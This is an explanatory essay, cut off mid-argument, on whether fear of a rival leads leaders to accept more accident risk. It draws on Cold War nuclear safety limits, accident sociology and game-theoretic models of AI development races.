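# Does Fear of a Rival Make Decision-Makers Accept More Accident Risk?

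## What is being asked and how it can be tested

Governments and companies that build dangerous technology have to decide when it is safe enough to use, often while a rival is building the same thing. Take a programme whose engineers want six more months for safety tests, and whose leaders believe a rival is three months behind. The leaders expect to finish second if they wait, but going ahead now means accepting whatever danger the tests would have uncovered. Some leaders would skip the tests even without a rival, because they are careless or short of money, and some would wait whatever the rival did. The open question is how many leaders knowingly accept the danger because they have a rival, and would have waited without one.

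Perceived threat is what decision-makers believe about a rival, whether or not it is true. A rival that has given up can frighten them as much as one about to succeed if they don't know it has stopped. Perceived threat combines how bad they think the rival's success would be with how close they think the rival is to it. A leader has little reason to rush safety tests if the rival seems close but harmless, or if its success seems terrible but thirty years away.

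Accident risk is the chance of unintended harm from one's own programme, such as a reactor meltdown or a warhead exploding in storage. Harm that the rival causes on purpose is part of the threat. However, an accident can lead to a deliberate attack. The US Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) warned that people might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an attack and retaliate, or that an enemy might use the confusion to start a war.

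The acceptance threshold is the highest probability of an accident at which a decision-maker still goes ahead. Suppose the leaders in the example would refuse a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if they had no rival, but would accept it with a rival three months behind. The rival has then raised their threshold, and the danger is accepted risk because they know about it and choose to go ahead. Now suppose the chance is still 1 in 100, but their engineers wrongly estimate it at 1 in a million. The danger is then unrecognised risk, and the leaders' threshold may not have changed.

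Skipped tests fall between these cases, because leaders who cancel a test do not know what it would have found but do know that they have not looked. Pressure can also change leaders' estimate of the risk without changing how much risk they will accept. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an essay on military competition, distinguishes organisations that take a measured risk from those that distort their own perception of it. Competition with a rival could therefore make a programme more dangerous by distorting perception, even if no one agreed to accept more risk.

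It also matters who would be harmed. A private risk falls only on the side that takes it, as when a test rocket explodes on its own launch pad. A shared risk threatens both competitors and often third parties, as an accident that set off a nuclear war would. Even a private risk seldom falls on the person who signs the order. Crews fly the spacecraft, soldiers take the untried drug, and families live near the stored warheads. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in an Ohio University *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* (1984), listed risks to operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations, but not to leaders.

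Experiments give little support to the suspicion that leaders accept risks for others that they would refuse for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference, though people were more cautious for others than for themselves in medical decisions. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) predicted the same extra caution where physical safety is at stake, on the theory that people choose for others what society values. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) tested 1,337 working people, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. They chose between a safe and a risky option in a hypothetical scenario about pensions,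 lay-offs or pay, and their choices did not differ consistently when the outcome affected a client or colleague instead of themselves. Such choices are very different from a real decision that exposes a town to a reactor accident. Still, the studies are a reason to ask in each historical case who would have been hurt, rather than assume that the decision-maker was callous.

### How the limit became a number

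Most leaders never write down how much accident risk they will accept, so it is hard to see whether that threshold has changed. Nuclear engineers are the main exception. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) describes an early case from 1950, when experts were worried about the reactors at Hanford in Washington state, which produced plutonium for weapons. Their safety committee said it would stop worrying if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million. General Electric, the contractor, could not show this because the reactors had not run for long enough and the computers were too weak.

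The Army tried the same thing for weapons in 1955. Its analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years, worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar harm, and plotted how often each size occurred. They reasoned that the nation had survived these disasters, so it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. The 1957 study adopted their figures. The peacetime limit on the yearly chance of an accidental explosion was 1 in 100,000 for the largest hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for weapons of one to ten kilotons. The wartime limits were about ten times as high.

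These numbers are less firm than they look. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman worked backwards from the strictest one. He assumed that natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year and found that the limit made sense only if a single explosion would kill 50 million people, a toll he called ridiculously high. However, he matched the disaster rate to the peacetime column, while the 1957 text matches it to the wartime column. That reading implies a toll nearer 5 million, which is less absurd. Because the implied toll can change tenfold depending on how the table is read, the limit is a rough guide at best.

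The wartime column is the part most relevant to rivals. The officers argued that enemy action in a full-scale war would dwarf any accidents, so the acceptable accident rate should be whatever did not hamper operations. They then applied this looser rate in peacetime to weapons that stood ready for use, because a country that wants to be able to retaliate "must accept some degree of risk". A large warhead in ordinary storage could have a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding by accident over its lifetime, while a ready one could have a 1 in 50,000 chance. Part of the gap arises because the study assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready, so each ready weapon could carry ten times the risk for the same total. Another factor of ten comes from the decision to use the wartime rate. The study was circulated for the exchange of ideas and did not have the commander's approval, so it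 shows how some officers reasoned but does not establish what their superiors did.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define a risk threshold as the level of exposure above which someone must act to reduce the danger. They argue that talk of an AI arms race is now loosening limits that Cold War engineers established. But the 1957 figures show that the need to deter an enemy was already loosening some of those limits.

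The limits also tightened. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver) reports that by the late 1960s officials could not tell whether a stated probability was for one weapon or all of them, or for a year or a lifetime. In 1968 the defence official Carl Walske clarified the wording and set far stricter limits for failures of a weapon's own components: one in a billion over the weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) credits the change to two bomber crashes that spread radioactive material, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Accidents had therefore moved the threshold while the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued.

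In 1962 Bell Labs developed fault trees, diagrams that trace how small failures combine into a large one, for the American missile programme, and civilian reactor designers later adopted them. In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of many technologies to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" Regulators informally settled on a limit of one in a million for the chance of a major reactor accident. Nobody could check such a number against experience, and estimates varied enormously. According to Wellock, General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. An official who believed the company's figure would think the reactor met any limit ever proposed, and could run a serious risk without recognising it.

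### Why an accident during a rivalry proves little

A rivalry changes many things at once, and several of them cause accidents by themselves. A terrible accident in a programme with a rival therefore doesn't show that the rival made the programme's leaders reckless.

Competitors build new kinds of machines, and nobody knows a machine's accident rate before it has run. They also do more of what they already do, such as flying bombers. If one bomber flight in 10,000 ends in a crash, an air force with 1,000 flights a year will lose a bomber about once a decade. At 10,000 flights a year it will lose about one a year, though no single flight has become more dangerous. The commanders who ordered the extra flights may have accepted the extra crashes, or they may never have calculated how many to expect.

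Secrecy excludes experts who might have spotted a fault, and it later keeps the records from historians. Hellman reports that the writer Eric Schlosser had to request the 1957 study under the Freedom of Information Act and never obtained the Army study it drew on.

Deadline pressure can come from a rival, but also from a budget, an anniversary or a contract. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, which crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, in which a rotor loses lift as the aircraft descends. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. Scharre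 suspects that competition would make militaries accept still more risk, and it may, but the Osprey's deadline came from a budget.

Armed forces also tolerate many accidents in ordinary times. According to Scharre, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, and accidents made up nearly 32 per cent of all service members' deaths. Accidents in a military programme need no special explanation unless they exceed this ordinary rate.

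Rivalry does not fully explain what rivals build. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) draws on two classified American studies of the Cold War competition. A RAND study finished in 1973 found that the two sides reacted to each other slowly and only occasionally, and a Pentagon history finished in 1981 found that budgets, technology and the preferences of organisations shaped their responses. Soviet officials said after the Cold War that the main cause of their build-up was an industrial commission's wish to keep weapons production steady. *A Misleading Metaphor* argues for fewer constraints on American nuclear policy, and it deals with the size of arsenals, not their safety. But if rivalry only partly explains what a country builds, it would be rash to assume that it explains how carelessly the country builds it.

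### Three tests

Three questions help to separate the rival from everything that comes along with it.

If fear of a rival made leaders accept more accident risk, they should accept less once they learn that the rival has lost, given up or fallen far behind. If they still accept as much, money or momentum was probably the reason. This test needs a known date on which their belief changed, and it is weaker when much else changed on the same date, as happens at the end of a war.

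*Did similar programmes without a rival behave differently?* The Osprey is a useful comparison because it shows how much a tight budget alone can reduce testing. If programmes with rivals cut testing no more than that, the rival added little. No two programmes match exactly, so such a comparison can make one explanation more likely than another but will rarely settle the question.

*Do records made at the time show leaders weighing the rival against the danger?* Memoirs can't replace these records, because people who know how events turned out misremember what they expected. *Postdiction*, a review of how the mind revises its past, reports that after President Nixon's surprise visit to China, people overestimated how well they had predicted that relations would be restored. Feeling sure of a memory doesn't prevent this. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on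 the hindsight bias*, people returned to scenarios they had judged before. They gave the true outcome a probability of about 43 per cent when a scenario seemed new to them. The figure was 11 points higher when they recognised the scenario, and 25 points higher when they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. Participants in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* rated outcomes as less foreseeable once they knew them, yet their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened. A retired general who knows that the bomb did not go off may therefore remember the danger as smaller than it seemed at the time.

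Documents from the time can mislead, because officials who wanted money had good reason to write about the enemy, and those who ran a grave risk may have preferred not to record it. Even so, in some documents officials weighed the danger of an accident directly against the enemy threat. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project concluded in 1957 that the possibility of an accidental detonation was "not acceptable unless necessary to provide for an adequate national defense".

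People disagree about that "unless". One view is that a rival makes more accident risk worth taking, because losing to the rival is also a harm, and that leaders who see this will knowingly take the risk. Another is that organisations and deadlines cause the risk whatever the rival does. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) describes Perrow's version of this view, in which systems whose parts affect one another quickly and in unexpected ways will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. The third view is that shared danger restrains even frightened leaders, because there would be nothing left to win after a disaster that ruined both sides.

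## The view that fear of a rival makes more risk worth taking

The American officers who proposed looser accident limits for ready warheads in 1957 were weighing the danger of an accident against the danger from the enemy. Even a careful, clear-headed leader who weighs these dangers will accept more accident risk as the rival becomes more frightening.

### The threshold as a sum

Imagine leaders who can go ahead now or hold back until their programme is safe. If they go ahead, there is a chance p of an accident that does harm D, so the expected cost is p × D. If they hold back, the rival's chance of winning rises by q, and the rival's victory would do harm L, so the expected cost is q × L. Going ahead is the cheaper choice as long as p × D is less than q × L. The leaders' acceptance threshold, written p*, is the point at which the two costs are equal:

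p* = qL / D

Both parts of perceived threat raise this threshold. L is how bad the rival's success would be, and q is larger when the rival is close enough for a delay to matter. If holding back adds 30 percentage points to the rival's chance of success (q = 0.3), and the harm is 100 from defeat and 1,000 from an accident, the threshold is 3 per cent. If the leaders then learn that the rival is closer than they thought, and q doubles to 0.6, the threshold rises to 6 per cent, and a 5 per cent risk that they would have refused before is now worth taking.

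If the accident is a thousand times worse, so that D is 1,000,000, doubling q still doubles the threshold, but only from 0.003 to 0.006 per cent. A historian would struggle to detect so small a change, given how widely experts' estimates of accident risk have varied. The view can therefore be true even if frightened leaders turn down almost every catastrophic risk. With q at 0.3, they would accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster only if they thought defeat was at least a third as bad as the disaster.

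D is the harm the leaders count, which may be less than the harm an accident would do. If half the damage from a shared disaster would fall on other countries and the leaders ignore that half, their threshold rises from 3 to 6 per cent, as it would if the rival had come twice as close. Someone who saw only the higher threshold could not tell whether it came from fear of the rival or from indifference to foreigners.

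The formula also leaves out the rival's response. A rival that sees the leaders skip their tests may skip its own, which gives the leaders a reason to skip more. Game theorists have modeled races to work out where this cycle ends.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that later theorists have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though the model suits any technology with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance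 of causing one.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. When enmity is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, in three cases that differ in what the teams know. The numbers below are for two teams with µ at 1.

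In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Both teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, for a gain of 0.01 × s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by 0.01 in the half of races the team would have won anyway, for a loss of 0.005. The gain equals the loss when s is 1/(2e). Safety therefore settles at 0.5 when enmity is 1, leaving a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and at 1 when enmity is 0.5, leaving none.

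When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take the most risk, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. A team sets its safety at half its capability when enmity is 1, and at two thirds of its capability when enmity is 0.5. The more capable team always wins, so the worst outcomes come when both teams are weak.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win by dropping its own safety just below 0.3. That gives it nearly a 30 per cent chance of success, while standing aside would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the laggard could overtake only by abandoning all precautions. At an enmity of 0.5 the leader can stop at 0.4, because the laggard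 now gets something from the leader's success and would gain nothing by undercutting it.

Averaged over all the capabilities that the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity makes the race safer in every row, but by 50 points in one and only 11 in another. The effect of a threat therefore depends heavily on what the competitors know. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams know least. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble.

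Other conditions matter as much as enmity. When teams have no information and enmity is 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. If µ is 2, so that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, two uninformed teams take no risk even at an enmity of 1. The teams know the odds when they choose, so all the danger in the model is risk they have accepted.

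### Which competitor gambles

In the known-capability case, a close race is the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model in which states can wait and learn to use a technology more safely. If the states are bitterly opposed and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard risks using a technology it does not yet understand. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

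The threshold formula helps explain this. A hopeless laggard has a q close to zero, because the rival will win whether or not the laggard waits. A capable laggard may have a large q, because a gamble now could be its only chance of winning. Once it has caught up, it can wait for a safer version and still hope to win.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes what economists call risk compensation, in which people use a machine more boldly when it is safer. For example, leaders who accept at most a 3 per cent chance of disaster will not use a technology with a 5 per cent chance. If engineers reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the leaders will use it, and the world will face a 2 per cent danger that it did not face before, even though the leaders' threshold and the threat from their rival are unchanged. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit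 of safety work when competitors are not yet using their riskiest technologies.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, but luck also affects real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added a number for decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. When decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to take a risk, because cutting safety barely improves its chance of winning. Under the paper's formula, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 in an otherwise even race raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52 per cent if decisiveness is 1, and to about 73 per cent if it is 10.

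Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Knowing the rival's capability can reveal a close race, in which both sides neglect safety, or a wide gap, in which the side that is behind gives up. In their worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. But in their model, more enmity never makes states choose more safety, whatever the states know.

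A near prize can have a similar effect even if nobody weighs the danger. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models players who copy whichever strategy is most successful. When the prize was near and carelessness made a player 1.5 times as fast, players would have been better off all taking precautions once carelessness carried more than a 33 per cent chance of a setback. But careless play kept winning until that chance reached 78 per cent. When the prize was far off, cautious players did better over a much wider range of risks. Since the players never weigh a threat, the model shows how a race can reward recklessness without any leader deciding that the danger is worth it.

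### When the rival would run the risk anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even a very large shared disaster would not make either side hold back if each expects the other to go ahead. Suppose a technology costs 10 to build, has an even chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000, and is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first if there is no disaster. The side that goes first expects to lose 460. The side that waits expects to lose 500, because the disaster is just as likely and the waiting side has no chance of the prize. Going first is better by 40. If each side would lose 10,000 in the disaster, both would expect to lose far more, but going first would still be better by 40.

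The argument becomes stronger when leaders believe that the rival is less careful than they are. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. With q at 0.3, L at 100 and D at 1,000,000, the threshold was 0.003 per cent. Suppose the rival, if it got there first, would have a 10 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Holding back then adds a 3 per cent chance that the rival causes a catastrophe, and the leaders' threshold for their own programme rises to about 3 per cent. That is a thousand times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the rival's supposed carelessness rather than its hostility.

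This argument depends on the belief that the rival will not stop. If both sides in Tan's example held back, neither would lose anything. Other recent models allow for such mutual restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough hazard favours restraint, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), self-interest can favour a moratorium. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), whether the two sides hold back depends on trust in the other side's rationality.

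Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of wanting to win from the effect of neglecting harm to others. In his scenario, three AI companies race through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit set in their joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. The chance would be 12 per cent if speed no longer helped a company win the prize, and 33 per cent if the companies still competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger its own research added. Because rivalry and neglect multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct figure for rivalry's share of the extra danger. Gan puts it at 91 per cent if rivalry is removed first and 39 per cent if neglect is removed first.

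Gan also calculated the effect of risk compensation. In his scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's worked example. He also assumed how fast the companies race and then chose how strong the rivalry had to be to produce that speed, so the model cannot confirm that rivalry is what makes real companies race.

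### What the models take for granted

Enmity has the same weakness. Armstrong and colleagues plot their results at values of 1 and 0.5, and Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly use 0.9, but neither group estimated these values from what governments said or did. Emery-Xu and colleagues do say that enmity is high if the states are already hostile or if the technology would greatly change the balance of power between them. They therefore expect little corner-cutting on something like a new fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy.

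In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, the only drawback of caution is a worse place in the race, so a team with no rival would choose complete safety. Real teams take risks even without a rival. The Osprey programme, for example, skipped most of its tests of one hazard to meet a funding deadline. The models can show how a rival would add to the danger, but not how much of the corner-cutting in a real programme would have happened without one.

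Both models also cap enmity at 1, so no competitor ever prefers a disaster to defeat. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams with enmity above 1 but leave them aside. Without the cap, leaders could consider defeat worse than disaster. If holding back also made defeat certain, the threshold would rise above 100 per cent, and they would choose certain disaster over certain defeat.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which they take to mean that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. If several powers did so at once, they write, the result would be global Russian roulette. They want governments to limit the risk of losing control to a few in a million.

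Their fear is coherent. Officials who believed that waiting made defeat certain would accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if they thought defeat was at least a tenth as bad as losing control. But a slogan is poor evidence of how much risk officials will approve. Even for all-out war with the Soviet Union, the officers in 1957 proposed limiting the accident risk to about 1 in 10,000 a year for the largest bombs, though they allowed about 1 in 12 for much smaller ones.

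Leaders may also be wrong about the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how a state that thinks it is behind will choose a riskier course. Yet by their figures the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead. Fear of falling behind may have started the build-up, but it cannot explain why the build-up continued. The case also concerns how many missiles the country built, and offers little evidence of how safely it built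 them.

A similar mistake may be happening now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), although many Americans say a race is already under way. If they are right, American leaders who take extra risks to beat China are overestimating q. Those risks would not be worth taking, but leaders would still accept them because the threshold depends on what they believe.

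Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four beliefs that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires. They define AGI as AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. The beliefs are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate the world, that national security depends on who controls it, and that others are racing or soon will be. They question the second belief because the winner's advantage may be smaller than it looks, which would reduce L. They object more fundamentally to the fourth, because a country influences whether its opponent races and so should not treat the opponent's plans as fixed. In the threshold formula, q does not depend on what the leaders have done before. But if an earlier sprint convinced the rival to hurry, the leaders created part of the threat that now makes the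 risk seem worth taking.

### Two policies from the same equation

People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about what to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the next decade of AI reportedly influenced American policy circles, wanted the United States to keep a lead over China and use it for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner argued that a two-year lead would allow a country to stop for six months of tests, which a two-week lead would not. Armstrong and colleagues preferred to reduce enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, running joint projects or agreeing on common aims.

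In the model, increasing the leader's lead and reducing enmity can improve safety equally. When capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. Doubling the lead or halving enmity would raise it to 0.4.

A lead is less dependable outside the model. The leader has to know that it is ahead, and in the late 1950s the United States did not know that it was ahead in missiles. The leader also has to use its lead for safety. It always does so in the model, where a lead has no other use, but a real government might prefer to stay as far ahead as possible. A capable and bitter rival that is behind may also gamble, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give one country a monopoly on power.

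Reducing enmity avoids these problems but has its own. Leaders cannot just decide to fear a rival less, and they would be wrong to if the rival's victory would be a catastrophe. Teams that cooperate by sharing discoveries also learn how close they are to each other, which can make a highly decisive race more dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that might work between competitors who remain hostile, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

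In the known-capability case, the leader cuts its safety because the laggard would otherwise undercut it, and the laggard would do so because it fears the leader's victory. The laggard's fear of the leader therefore matters most, and the leader can reduce it, for instance by making credible promises about how it would use its success. Hostile measures can increase the fear, which can cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by measures so hostile that enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, its safety level stays at 0.4.

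## The views that organisations cause the risk or that shared danger limits it

The race models assume that competitors know the odds of disaster and choose how much risk to take. But sociologists who study accidents often describe organisations that run risks nobody chose, and that would have run them even without an enemy.

### Accidents that nobody chose

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after more than half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

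Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if it has so little slack that one failure sets off others before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand why it failed. Nuclear plants and weapon systems have both properties, which makes them hard to manage, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises but tight coupling calls for quick orders from the top. Perrow saw no clear solution except a massive redesign, and he thought society should abandon some of the most dangerous systems.

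Perrow used "normal" to mean inescapable, not frequent. He thought most accidents were preventable failures of single parts, and he attributed the Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. He named production pressure as one cause of preventable accidents, and believed it was growing because of global competition, privatisation and weak regulation. A military rival could create the same pressure. Perrow's theory therefore rules out a rival as a cause only of the rare accidents that happen when nobody is hurrying.

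The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people who notice a warning can stop seeing it as one, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises it, people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

Suppose a valve that should never leak leaks slightly on one flight, and the crew returns safely. The engineers decide that a slight leak is acceptable. When it leaks a little more, they compare it with the last flight instead of the original design. Each safe return makes them more confident than it should. If the leak has a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the craft on each flight, the chance of 20 safe flights in a row is still 67 per cent. Managers who would never knowingly accept a 1 in 50 risk can therefore run one for years without becoming more willing to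 accept risk.

Luck hides danger in industry too. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, the US government found that 17 releases at American plants in 20 years could have been as deadly. None became a catastrophe, because conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby were different. Perrow suspected that this luck is one reason powerful people keep building such plants.

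### Why organisations fail to learn

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to test Perrow's theory against a more hopeful one, which holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology safely. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions for this, which include leaders who put safety first, back-up systems, constant training and learning from near misses. Sagan found that the arsenal's accidents and near misses fitted Perrow's theory better. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the hopeful theory is much use for complex, high-risk systems. If the hopeful theory is right, though, safety depends partly on leaders' priorities, which fear of a rival could change.

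Sagan gives two reasons why organisations do not learn from their mistakes. People can handle only so much information, so they rely on routines and accept the first tolerable option. Units within an organisation also protect their own interests, which may differ from the country's. According to Sagan's *The limits of safety* (1993), political manoeuvring and even cover-ups limited what people learned from dangerous nuclear incidents. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he calls the United States a tough test of his argument, because its armed forces are highly professional and under strong civilian control. If self-interest undermines safety there, he expects it to do more harm in other countries.

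Secrecy also makes learning harder. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialists in one part of an organisation lose sight of what other parts are doing. A National Academies volume on intelligence analysis points out that classified work adds deliberate secrecy, which protects information from adversaries but also isolates colleagues from one another. Having an enemy can therefore make accidents more likely even if nobody decides to accept more risk.

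Self-interest and fear of the enemy are often hard to separate. *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories got new safety systems into American nuclear weapons despite opposition from senior Air Force officers and civilians. The engineers had to fight a "parochial organizational tendency to cover up failures", which could exist in any bureaucracy. But their opponents also feared a loss of military readiness, which matters only if there is an enemy.

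### The enemy as an excuse

People judge a risk differently after an accident. Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it had an accident, and the inspectors then called the plant an accident waiting to happen. Officials who have to explain an accident can reinterpret their motives in the same way. "We had to hurry because of the enemy" is a more respectable explanation than "we wanted to keep our budget", and they may come to believe it.

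Interested groups can also exaggerate an enemy in advance. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, refer to past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats because they had privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. They see a similar pattern in the technology industry's lobbying about China. A weapons laboratory, for example, gains a great deal from a new programme that costs each taxpayer very little. Its privileged information matters as much as this interest, because outsiders cannot easily check its warnings if the evidence is secret.

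The Air Force's overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s partly fits this pattern, since the Air Force would operate the new American missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* reports that the Army and Navy disagreed, but officials sidelined their views. But the Army and Navy had an interest in a low estimate, because they competed with the Air Force for money.

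People who exaggerate are sometimes sincere. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on AI and national security, gives the example of the physicist Edward Teller, who helped persuade American officials of untrue claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The essay attributes this to his hawkishness, which suggests he may have believed the claims.

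A false warning can also frighten leaders, so exaggeration does not refute the view that fear makes them accept more risk. Exaggeration supports the organisational view only if the people who took the risk disbelieved the warning or had decided before they heard it.

If organisations cause the risk, programmes without a rival should have similar accidents, and risk-taking should not fall when a threat ends. Sagan wrote after the Cold War that the risk of serious nuclear accidents was still unacceptably high, although the risk of deliberate war had fallen. This fits that view, but the accident risk could have fallen and still been unacceptable. Even if risk-taking did not fall, fear might have started it, because people can keep to a routine long after its purpose has gone.

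Perrow also criticised investigators who blame an accident on two unusual conditions they found afterwards, without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. Anyone who blames an accident on fear of a rival needs to make the same comparison.

### How shared danger could restrain leaders

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argues that leaders don't have to be brilliant to avoid a nuclear war, only sensitive to the damage it would do. He thinks this damage is so obvious that leaders "will shrink in horror" from starting one. Waltz was writing about deliberate war, but his reasoning also applies to accidents that could start a war or ruin both sides. Sagan replies that preventing accidents may be in a country's interest but not in that of the units that handle its weapons.

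Fear of the enemy can even pay for safety. A warhead that explodes in storage destroys part of the arsenal that was meant to deter the enemy. The simple threshold formula, p* = qL / D, leaves this out, because D is only the direct harm of an accident. If an accident would also raise the rival's chance of winning by m, its full cost is D + mL, and the threshold becomes:

p* = qL / (D + mL)

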